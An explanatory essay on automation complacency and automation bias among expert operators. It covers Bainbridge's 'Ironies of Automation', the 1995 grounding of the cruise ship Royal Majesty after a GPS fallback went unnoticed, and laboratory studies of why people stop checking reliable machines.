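# Automation that leaves its expert operators out, and the overconfidence that follows

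## What automation leaves for the human operator

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do, and it now covers mental work such as navigation and medical diagnosis as well as physical work. It seldom removes people entirely. Where a failure could kill someone or cost a great deal, the owners of an automated system usually keep a trained operator who supervises the machine and has to step in when it fails. Engineers call this supervisory control, as opposed to direct control, such as steering by hand. An officer on the bridge of a ship that steers itself, an airline pilot with the autopilot engaged, and an analyst reading through an AI agent's output are all supervisory operators. Even skilled operators can go a long time without noticing that the machine has failed, and feel confident throughout. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment,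 have worked on this problem for more than forty years.

The change of role has obvious benefits. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that automation cut the crew of a cargo ship or oil tanker from 30 to 40 people to as few as 8 to 12 over forty years. But it can also leave the remaining operators with less information. A driver who steers by hand sees the road and feels the forces on the steering wheel, but may lose that feel with automatic lane-keeping. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. Automation can also add work. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, found that airline pilots had to keep track of the automation as well as the aircraft, gathering data from many displays to work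 out what the flight computer would do next.

### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the field starts from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and used "irony" for a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, recalls that managers, designers and regulators called for taking people out of such systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators partly blamed on operator errors. Bainbridge explained why removing people would not solve the problem.

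A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to do without them still leaves them every task that the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to deal with the designer's own mistakes, which Bainbridge counted as a major source of operating problems. Nobody may have asked whether all this adds up to a job that a person can do. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

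Taking over from the automation requires manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching the automation may handle the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

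Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

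People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Automatic alarms then have to do the monitoring, and someone must notice if they fail. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The plant also cannot give the job to someone without training because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point, unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

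The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so nobody can follow its calculations as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make these decisions, it is hard to see why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

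Automatic control can also hide the faults that operators are there to find. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and a controller keeps the level gauge on target by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. Once the valve is fully open, the level drops, and the operator only then notices the fault, which is hours old and which the controller can no longer correct. Bainbridge proposed that the automation should also monitor for unusual movements (here, those of the valve), and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This rule conflicts with graceful degradation, a quality engineers often admire, in which performance worsens gradually under strain. People tend to degrade this way, but a machine that does so gives its supervisor no clear moment to act.

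The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. It is common experience that unused skills fade, and the hidden fault follows from how a controller works. But Bainbridge's claim that monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes further than the evidence, because the classic vigilance experiments gave people little to do except wait for a faint signal, while a working operator has other cues and often a colleague. The paper did not argue against automation. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and thought that if engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The warnings are still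 considered relevant. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, considered the problems unresolved 34 years later, and *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) applies the original warnings to AI and adds five new ones, including the difficulty of understanding AI systems and recognizing their limits.

### What operators lose track of

System state means what the machine is doing now, what data it is using, and what it will do next. A driver whose car has cruise control knows the system state if she knows whether the control is on, what speed it is set to, and whether the car will brake for the lorry ahead. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that "User awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively", so it requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation.

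Many machines have modes, settings that change what the same input does or what the same display means. With caps lock on, for example, the keys that normally type a password produce the wrong one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a textbook on human error, attributes such slips to the combination of a user who has lost track of the mode and a device whose response to the same action depends on the mode.

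An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, that the user did not expect from the automation, as when a phone's navigation app changes the route mid-journey and sends the driver off the motorway. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies with airline crews. Pilots described incidents with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the pilots had gaps in their understanding of it, and the displays gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, and seldom from the displays. For instance, they might notice only when the aircraft flew through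 the altitude at which they expected it to level off, when they might have little time to recover.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. A shopper who stops reading supermarket receipts after years of correct ones is complacent if the till's occasional errors cost more money than the time spent reading is worth. Rarely checking a reliable machine can therefore be sensible. But suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 runs, an unnoticed failure wastes 1,000 hours of work, and a one-minute check always finds the fault. Skipping the check saves one minute but loses an average of six (1,000 hours divided by 10,000), so the user should check every time. Yet about 82 percent of users will see no failure in their first 2,000 runs (0.9999 to the power of 2,000), and checking will seem to them a waste of time. Laboratory experiments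 have reproduced this drift away from checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. For example, a walker might believe a phone's forecast of a dry afternoon despite the black cloud overhead. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" for "from" in a letter because the spelling checker did not underline it. In a commission error, the user acts on wrong automated advice, as when the writer lets the checker wrongly change a surname. Complacency can also produce omission errors, and an observer often cannot easily tell whether an operator failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked and discounted it.

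An operator is out of the loop when they have only been monitoring and so lack the current knowledge or the practice needed to take over. A driver whose phone dies halfway through a trip it was navigating is in the same position, unsure where they are and out of practice with a map.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 paper that gave the field its standard classification, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four relations between people and automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the operator, whose role becomes a by-product that fits Bainbridge's description of a collection of leftover tasks. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate disuse with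 paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. Abuse matters when assigning blame because it can cause misuse and disuse that investigators later attribute to the operator alone.

Operators need calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. But Lee and Seppelt report that trust changes slowly, that it can stay low after the automation performs badly even once it has recovered, and that it sometimes depends on irrelevant details such as the interface's colours and layout. Reliance also depends on how confident operators are in their own ability. In one study of a route-planning aid that Lee and Seppelt cite, the gap between operators' trust in the aid and their confidence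 in themselves strongly predicted whether they relied on it.

### Overconfidence in oneself, in the tool and in the combination

Operators are overconfident when they overestimate how often they, the tool, or the two together are right. These are separate errors, and they can push behaviour in opposite directions.

Sarter and Woods found something close to overconfidence in oneself when they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission. At one point air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and 14 also believed in at least one inappropriate method that could have delayed their response. In an aborted takeoff, 65 percent did not realise that the automatic throttle still controlled the engines' thrust. Some of these pilots could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had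 the knowledge but failed to apply it during the takeoff. The sample was small and the study did not measure how firmly the pilots held their false beliefs, but a pilot who believes a wrong method will work has no reason to look for the right one.

People who are too sure of their own ability tend towards disuse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Overconfidence in the tool leads instead to misuse, and it may develop easily. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety staff, people are less likely to question automation once they perceive it as right at least 70 percent of the time.

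Overconfidence in the combination is easier to miss, because a person can judge the machine and the expert correctly and still overestimate how well they perform together. Suppose a machine errs in 10 cases out of 1,000, and an expert working alone and paying attention would catch nine in ten of those errors. These figures suggest that one error in 1,000 cases will get through. But the expert's figure comes from doing the work, and supervising is a different task. If the expert catches only one error in ten after months of correct outputs, nine get through, which is nine times the estimate even though both original figures were accurate.

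*Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that a language model's fluent, confident explanation can raise users' sense of their own understanding as well as their trust in the AI, because following an explanation feels the same as merely reading one. Such a user counts the AI's answer twice, once as the tool's output and again as their own independent opinion. However, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how language models assess their own knowledge, cites a finding that AI tools can reduce people's overconfidence while sometimes making them less precise judges of their own performance.

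Expertise partly helps with these problems. In the simulator study, the pilots with more experience of the automation were better at choosing among its modes, while the others tended to use one familiar mode for everything. PSQH reports that users who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. But the experiment with 249 people suggests that when users are more confident than competent, the confidence that protects them from bad advice also leads them to reject good advice. Experts can also misjudge their own ability, because they don't notice that a skill has faded from lack of use until they need it, and because they have often used the tool the longest without trouble.

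Operators' expertise can mislead other people about how well the automation works. Woods and Sarter found that pilots usually made up for clumsy automation with private tricks, cautions they passed to one another, and rules about when to switch it off. Breakdowns between crew and machine still occurred in ordinary flying, but mostly without serious consequences. A poor design could therefore have a good safety record, which managers might credit to the technology. Woods and Sarter observed that people seemed to expect spending on automation to reduce the need to spend on human expertise, and that airlines were under heavy pressure to shorten training. Training managers told them that there wasn't enough time to teach the new systems.

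## The grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

The officers of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship built in 1992, had long experience at sea but little training on its automated bridge. On 9 June 1995 the ship left Bermuda for Boston, 677 nautical miles away, with 1,509 people aboard. (All miles below are nautical miles, each 1.85 kilometres.) About 34 hours later it ran onto a sandbank near Nantucket Island, off Massachusetts, 17 miles west of where the officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million. The weather was clear and the sea calm. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the only fault in the navigation equipment was a broken connection in an antenna cable.

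### A drift of half a knot

The ship had an integrated bridge system, which puts the controls and the data from many instruments at one console. Its autopilot could follow a route that the navigator had programmed. Wind and current push a ship sideways, so a fixed compass heading will not keep it on its route. The autopilot had to keep comparing the ship's position with the route and steer slightly into the wind to compensate. It got the position from a GPS receiver, which calculates it from satellite signals.

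About 52 minutes after departure, the cable from the GPS antenna on the bridge roof separated far enough to interrupt the signal. It came back briefly a quarter of an hour later, then stopped permanently. Investigators could time the loss because, from then until the ship reached Boston, an automatic log at the back of the bridge recorded courses of 197 and 0 degrees, although the ship was steering about 336.

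Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's current position from its last known position, using its speed and heading. If a ship heads due north at 10 knots (10 nautical miles an hour) for two hours, dead reckoning puts it 20 nautical miles north of where it started. If a current also carries the ship a mile west, the estimate will be a mile too far east.

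These estimates always placed the ship close to its route, so the autopilot stopped correcting for the wind, which pushed the ship west-southwest for the rest of the voyage. The ship drifted 17 miles in the roughly 33.5 hours between the first loss of signal at 12:52 pm and the grounding at 10:25 pm the next day, an average of about half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for about 11 of those miles. Wind on the ship's tall sides added to the drift.

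The ship was moving forward at 14 to 19 knots, so its true path differed from its heading by about two degrees at most, which nobody looking out of the window would notice on the open ocean. Comparing the ship's two navigation systems would also have revealed little for the first hour or two, because the navigator expected them to disagree by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda.

### Where the warning was lost

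A fallback is a cruder method that a machine switches to when its usual one fails. Having one made sense when Raytheon designed the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational. A fallback becomes dangerous when users cannot easily tell that the machine has switched. The receiver produced warnings, but the officers noticed none of them.

When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it chirped for about a second, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on it displayed "SOL" (short for "solution", meaning that it could not calculate a satellite position) and "DR" (for dead reckoning). *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) points out that these letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, on a screen about 7.5 by 9 centimetres, and that the receiver was on a chart table behind a curtain. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995),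 an urgent letter from early in the investigation, puts the receiver about 15 feet behind the console from which the officers ran the ship. The position digits looked the same as before, although they now gave an estimate instead of a satellite measurement. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The receiver sent its position to the autopilot in NMEA 0183, a standard format from the National Marine Electronics Association. Each message began with a code for the type of device sending it. The standard also had codes for the method a combined receiver was using, such as GPS or Loran, but none for dead reckoning. Raytheon's engineers therefore kept the GPS code at all times and used a marker later in the message to flag bad data. Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* gives a simplified version. Before the cable broke, the messages read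 "GPS", the time, the latitude, the longitude and "valid". Afterwards the format was the same, but the last word was "invalid".

The autopilot's software did not check the marker. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, assumed that a device with the GPS code would send only satellite positions, and that a receiver that lost the satellites would leave the position blank, stop sending, or repeat the same position. The company learned during the ship's construction that a second radio system would take over if GPS failed, but nobody mentioned dead reckoning. The NTSB traced the mismatch to the gap in the standard, but also concluded that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot check the marker, since the company claimed compatibility with the standard.

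As another safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a real test as long as the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both devices were doing the same calculation with data from the same compass and speed sensor, and the autopilot regularly restarted its estimate from the receiver's latest position. The two results therefore agreed however far the ship drifted.

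A receiver without dead reckoning would have been safer. When investigators cut off the speed and heading data as well as the satellite signal, the receiver kept sending its last position unchanged. A ship at 19 knots covers 200 metres in about 20 seconds, so with the autopilot following its route, a frozen position would have set off the alarm in less than a minute. Raytheon had added dead reckoning so that the ship would always have a position, but this hid the kind of failure that Bainbridge had asked designers to make obvious.

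The officers relied mainly on a radar screen at the central console, which showed a map of the route and the surrounding buoys over the radar picture. The ship's position on this map also came from the GPS receiver, and nothing on the screen changed when the receiver switched to dead reckoning.

Two checks are independent only if no single fault can make both wrong. Suppose two navigation systems each fail on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if both rely on one sensor that fails on one day in 1,000, the second system adds no protection against that failure, and agreement between the two doesn't show that the sensor is working. The Royal Majesty's officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart therefore matched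 the radar map, and the captain found the two in agreement whenever he visited the bridge.

### Evidence from outside the receiver

The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. Its receiver was close to the GPS receiver and showed the correct position after the grounding. The autopilot received data from both but could use only one at a time. STN Atlas had not designed it to compare them, so the officers had to do that themselves. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, testified that he considered Loran-C a backup and did not use it to check GPS. The chief officer, who had the previous watch, testified that he compared the two at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, which Degani puts at 14 miles by 5 pm. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

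Lützhöft and Dekker argue that seeing a position error in two sets of digits takes considerable mental work unless someone plots them. That could explain why an officer might miss a small difference on the first evening, but it is less convincing for the second evening. Jim Austin, a writer on ship collisions, reports in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* that the two longitude readings would have been about 25 minutes apart by then (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), which anyone who read both numbers should have noticed.

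The depth sounder's alarm could have alerted the officers even if they suspected nothing. They normally set it to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In harbour they set it to zero so that it would not sound constantly, and on this voyage nobody changed it back. Perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, the ship passed over shallows that would have triggered the alarm at its normal setting. The second officer could also have pressed a button to display the depth on the console, but he did not.

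Ships approaching Boston follow separate northbound and southbound lanes with a line of buoys between them. The first buoy on the way north is BA. At about 6:45 pm the chief officer saw an object on the radar where the map showed BA, at the time, distance and bearing he expected. The ship passed the object at about 7:20 pm, but he could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. It was probably another buoy, AR, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of BA. By then the ship had drifted at half a knot for about 30.5 hours, so by coincidence it was also about 15 miles west-southwest of its supposed position, and the map was off by the same amount.

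The chief officer took the radar echo as confirmation that the ship was on course. The echo was independent of the GPS receiver, but it showed only that something was there, and he relied on the map to decide what it was. When the master phoned to ask about BA, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to identify it by eye, and the master did not ask.

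The second officer took over at 8 pm and never saw the next buoy, BB, but twice told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He relied on the map to dismiss the missing buoy, which was evidence that the map was wrong. The ship's written procedures required officers to call the master if they failed to see an expected navigation mark, so his answer also kept that clue from the master.

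At about 8:30 pm a lookout reported a yellow light. Both lookouts then reported several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the Boston lanes. A few minutes after 10:10 pm one of them reported blue and white water straight ahead, a sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged these reports but took no action. The radar would have shown Nantucket at its 12-mile range, but he had reduced the range to 6 miles. Lützhöft and Dekker describe this as normal practice near a coast because it makes nearby dangers easier to see.

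The crews of two fishing boats also noticed that the ship was in the wrong place and radioed it. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, if he heard them at all. The fishermen called only for a "cruise boat", conveyed no urgency, spoke Portuguese to each other between calls, and gave a position about 17 miles from where he thought the ship was.

At about 10:20 pm the ship swerved unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

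### What experience had taught the officers

The officers had seen the receiver lose its satellites before. The ship's structure or tall buildings in port sometimes blocked the signal for a few minutes. The calculated position then became erratic and the radar map jumped around, which the crew called "chopping". The autopilot's position alarm usually sounded too. By trial and error, the officers had found that if they switched the autopilot to a different mode before acknowledging the alarm, the map stayed still and they could keep using it until the signal returned.

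In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce chopping, and the crew complained much less afterwards. But the cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and it had been painted over at least twice. The NTSB could not determine what had broken the connection.

The officers had learned from chopping to expect GPS failures to be obvious. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm was silent, so they saw no reason to doubt the position. The letters SOL and DR on the receiver were the primary sign of trouble and the alarm was a backup, but the crew had come to rely on the alarm alone. The NTSB called this a primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry. The officers knew what the letters meant, but had seen them so often during chopping that they may have learned to pay them little attention. The investigators also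 thought that three and a half years of reliable service may have convinced the officers they did not need a second source of position.

STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It suggested automating the oversight in the next stage of development, but until then the navigator still had to do it.

The master had been at sea for 32 years and the second officer had held a licence for 11, but neither had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge system. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator training, but the cruise line did not buy it and no regulation required it. During three weeks of on-the-job training, the second officer watched colleagues use the system and operated it himself in routine conditions. He probably had very little practice recognising a malfunction.

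### Over-reliance or poor design

The NTSB began its statement of probable cause with the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

Lützhöft and Dekker object that the investigators cited research showing that people monitor automation poorly, then faulted the officers for doing so. They argue that listing what the officers should have done does not explain what they did, and ask why each action made sense to them at the time. The letters on the receiver's screen were available but not observable, because an officer who went to the chart table for a position would look at the digits and find what he expected. They suggest that the second officer may have seen little difference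 between reporting a buoy and reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's expected position. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had seen everyone else on the bridge navigate by the map.

The two accounts are closer than this criticism suggests, because the NTSB also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited the people operating it. The design argument is strongest for the first day, when the ship seemed to behave normally and the only signs of trouble were on small displays behind the console. It is weaker for the last two hours, because the second officer had reasons to trust the map but knew he had not seen the buoy. If he had answered the master honestly, the master might have investigated.

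Austin, by contrast, criticises the NTSB for concentrating on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". He thinks the main cause was the officers' failure to use all the available information, since the radar, the depth sounder and Loran-C could each have alerted them. That is true, but three officers and a master relied on the same receiver for a day and a half. This seems more like a shared habit, which designers can plan for, than one person's carelessness.

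### What changed afterwards

In August 1995, while still investigating, the NTSB asked the US Coast Guard, shipping associations, STN Atlas and the National Marine Electronics Association to alert operators or equipment makers to the accident, and they did. The cruise line had already replaced the receiver. According to the NTSB's letter, the new one had no dead-reckoning mode and sent blank positions when it lost the satellite signal, which should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. STN Atlas later updated its software and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from its systems.

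The NTSB made 28 further recommendations in 1997. In a *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Raytheon, it asked for alarms that sound until someone silences them and a code that identifies the receiver's mode. In another *Safety Recommendation* (1997), to the International Chamber of Shipping, it asked for bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. The NTSB also asked for a failure modes and effects analysis of each system, in which engineers work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. The investigators thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the Royal Majesty's problems.

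Version 2.3 of the data standard added a field for the receiver's mode, in which the code E, for "estimated", indicates dead reckoning. The documentation of GPSD, a program that reads GPS data, links the field to the needs of the US aviation regulator, so the accident may not have been the reason for it. Receivers must also still mark a dead-reckoned position as not valid, according to *NMEA-0183 message*, a technical guide from the receiver maker Trimble. A manual from Furuno, a marine electronics company, describes equipment that shows dead-reckoned positions in red and ordinary satellite positions in green. But the equipment that receives the data still has to check these codes, and the Royal Majesty's receiver was already sending an "invalid" marker in 1995.

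International rules now address the receiving equipment too. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, included alert management in its *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007). The matching test standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2012) covers whether incoming data are valid and plausible. But eleven years after its accident report, the NTSB (2008) was still asking the Coast Guard to propose mandatory training for officers on ships with integrated bridges.

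Work on independent position checks continues. According to InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026), the agenda for June 2026 included standards for receivers that monitor the integrity of their own satellite positions, and standards for ranging mode, which fixes a ship's position from land-based radio signals, as Loran-C did.

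## Experiments on why people stop checking reliable machines

The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had worked well for three and a half years, and investigators suspected that this record had led the officers to stop checking it. Testing that suspicion requires comparing how often people check more and less reliable machines, which a single accident doesn't allow. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the early 1990s, mostly with students and professional pilots in flight simulators.

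### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that people monitor a machine badly when its reliability never changes. An earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design in detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and watched four gauges for faults.

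The computer helped only with the gauges. When a pointer drifted off centre, a red light usually came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the computer missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The researchers had warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

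There were 16 faults in every ten-minute block. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the varying group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 missed faults per block to find.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the varying group did better in every later block. After 40 minutes, the varying group was catching more than 80 percent of the faults that the computer missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The researchers turned off the automatic detection for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the varying group.

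Other explanations do not fit well. Both groups had caught most of the faults when they did the task by hand in training. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the varying group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

Within the constant group, people whose computer missed 7 faults in 16 monitored no better than those whose computer missed 2. The first computer was unreliable, so a good record cannot fully explain the poor monitoring. The researchers had predicted the main result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people often form a fixed view of something when they first meet it, and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. People have a reason to keep checking a machine whose performance changes.

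The effect also depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Similarly, in an earlier simulation of air traffic control monitoring, computer assistance did not make people worse at noticing aircraft conflicts that the computer missed.

Real equipment fails far less often than the computer in these experiments. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore gave people only one automation failure to find in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People with three tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failure than at noticing engine faults when they monitored by hand.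 More of them caught the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late, but the group with the simple vigilance task also got worse, so competing work is not the only cause of declining attention. In later experiments with more realistic reliability, people got worse at monitoring the system as they gained experience with it.

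### What an imperfect aid adds and takes away

The gauge experiments measured only omission errors. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick also tested commission errors. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

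The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students who had the aid missed 41 percent of these, compared with 3 percent for students without one. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 65 percent of the time. Only one student rejected all six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

The aid still raised the overall score from 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. Students with the aid got about 11 more correct than those without it on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If mistakes on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary mistakes, the aid would do more harm than good. An employer who keeps an operator specifically to catch the machine's failures presumably thinks those mistakes are much more harmful than that.

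The students who used the aid followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, so overconfidence in it does not easily explain these errors. The aid announced 94 percent of the events, and about 94 percent of its recommendations were correct, but the students' average guesses were about 81 and 82 percent. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, although a correlation can't show whether that attitude caused the errors.

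Skitka then tested several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages. Telling students they must verify the messages did not help significantly either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not omissions.

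One reason a second person may not help is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But in Skitka's own study, the second crew member's attention was divided because they were also doing multiplication problems.

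### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots rather than students earning course credit, who have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft. The pilots worked in "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show most of their information on electronic screens. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), they flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During the trip, the main alert display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could show whether an engine was burning.

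Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

In shutting down the engine, the pilots broke a rule they themselves endorsed. Acting on a doubtful fire warning can be sensible, since ignoring a real fire could be much worse than shutting down an engine unnecessarily, but the pilots did not give that reason. Sarter and Woods had found a similar gap in pilots who misjudged the automatic throttle during takeoff but could describe it correctly after the flight. A test of what operators know may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do.

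When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues varied whether pilots had to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check more, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

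The fire test had no comparison group without automation, but an earlier simulator study did. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how Mosier and others gave some pilots an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist. Even the lower rate is high for such a serious error.

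### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and proposed that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. An operator usually has several jobs and cannot watch everything. Neglecting a manual task has visible results within seconds, as when the target in the gauge experiment drifts away from the centre, but neglecting an automated task usually has no effect because the machine is working. The operator therefore shifts attention to the manual work. Each time nothing bad follows, the habit gets stronger, and when the machine does fail, the operator has stopped reading the display that shows it. How strong this effect is depends on the person, the situation and the machine.

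This account explains why the gauge experiments found poor monitoring only when people had other tasks. It explains automation bias less completely. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with a single task, including clinicians reading heart traces. Even people with nothing else to do can save effort by accepting the machine's answer.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, the user follows the machine without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, the user knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. Attention explains the weak form well, but the strong form seems to require a belief that the machine is more likely to be right. An experiment that records only which button someone pressed cannot distinguish the two forms.

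Experiments by Skitka and others suggest that believing computers make better decisions matters more when the evidence is easy to get. When all the information was in plain view, people who held this belief were much more likely to follow a computer's advice that contradicted the information. When people had to look for the information, the belief was only weakly related to these commission errors, and whether they made the effort to look mattered more.

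### Whether expertise or practice helps

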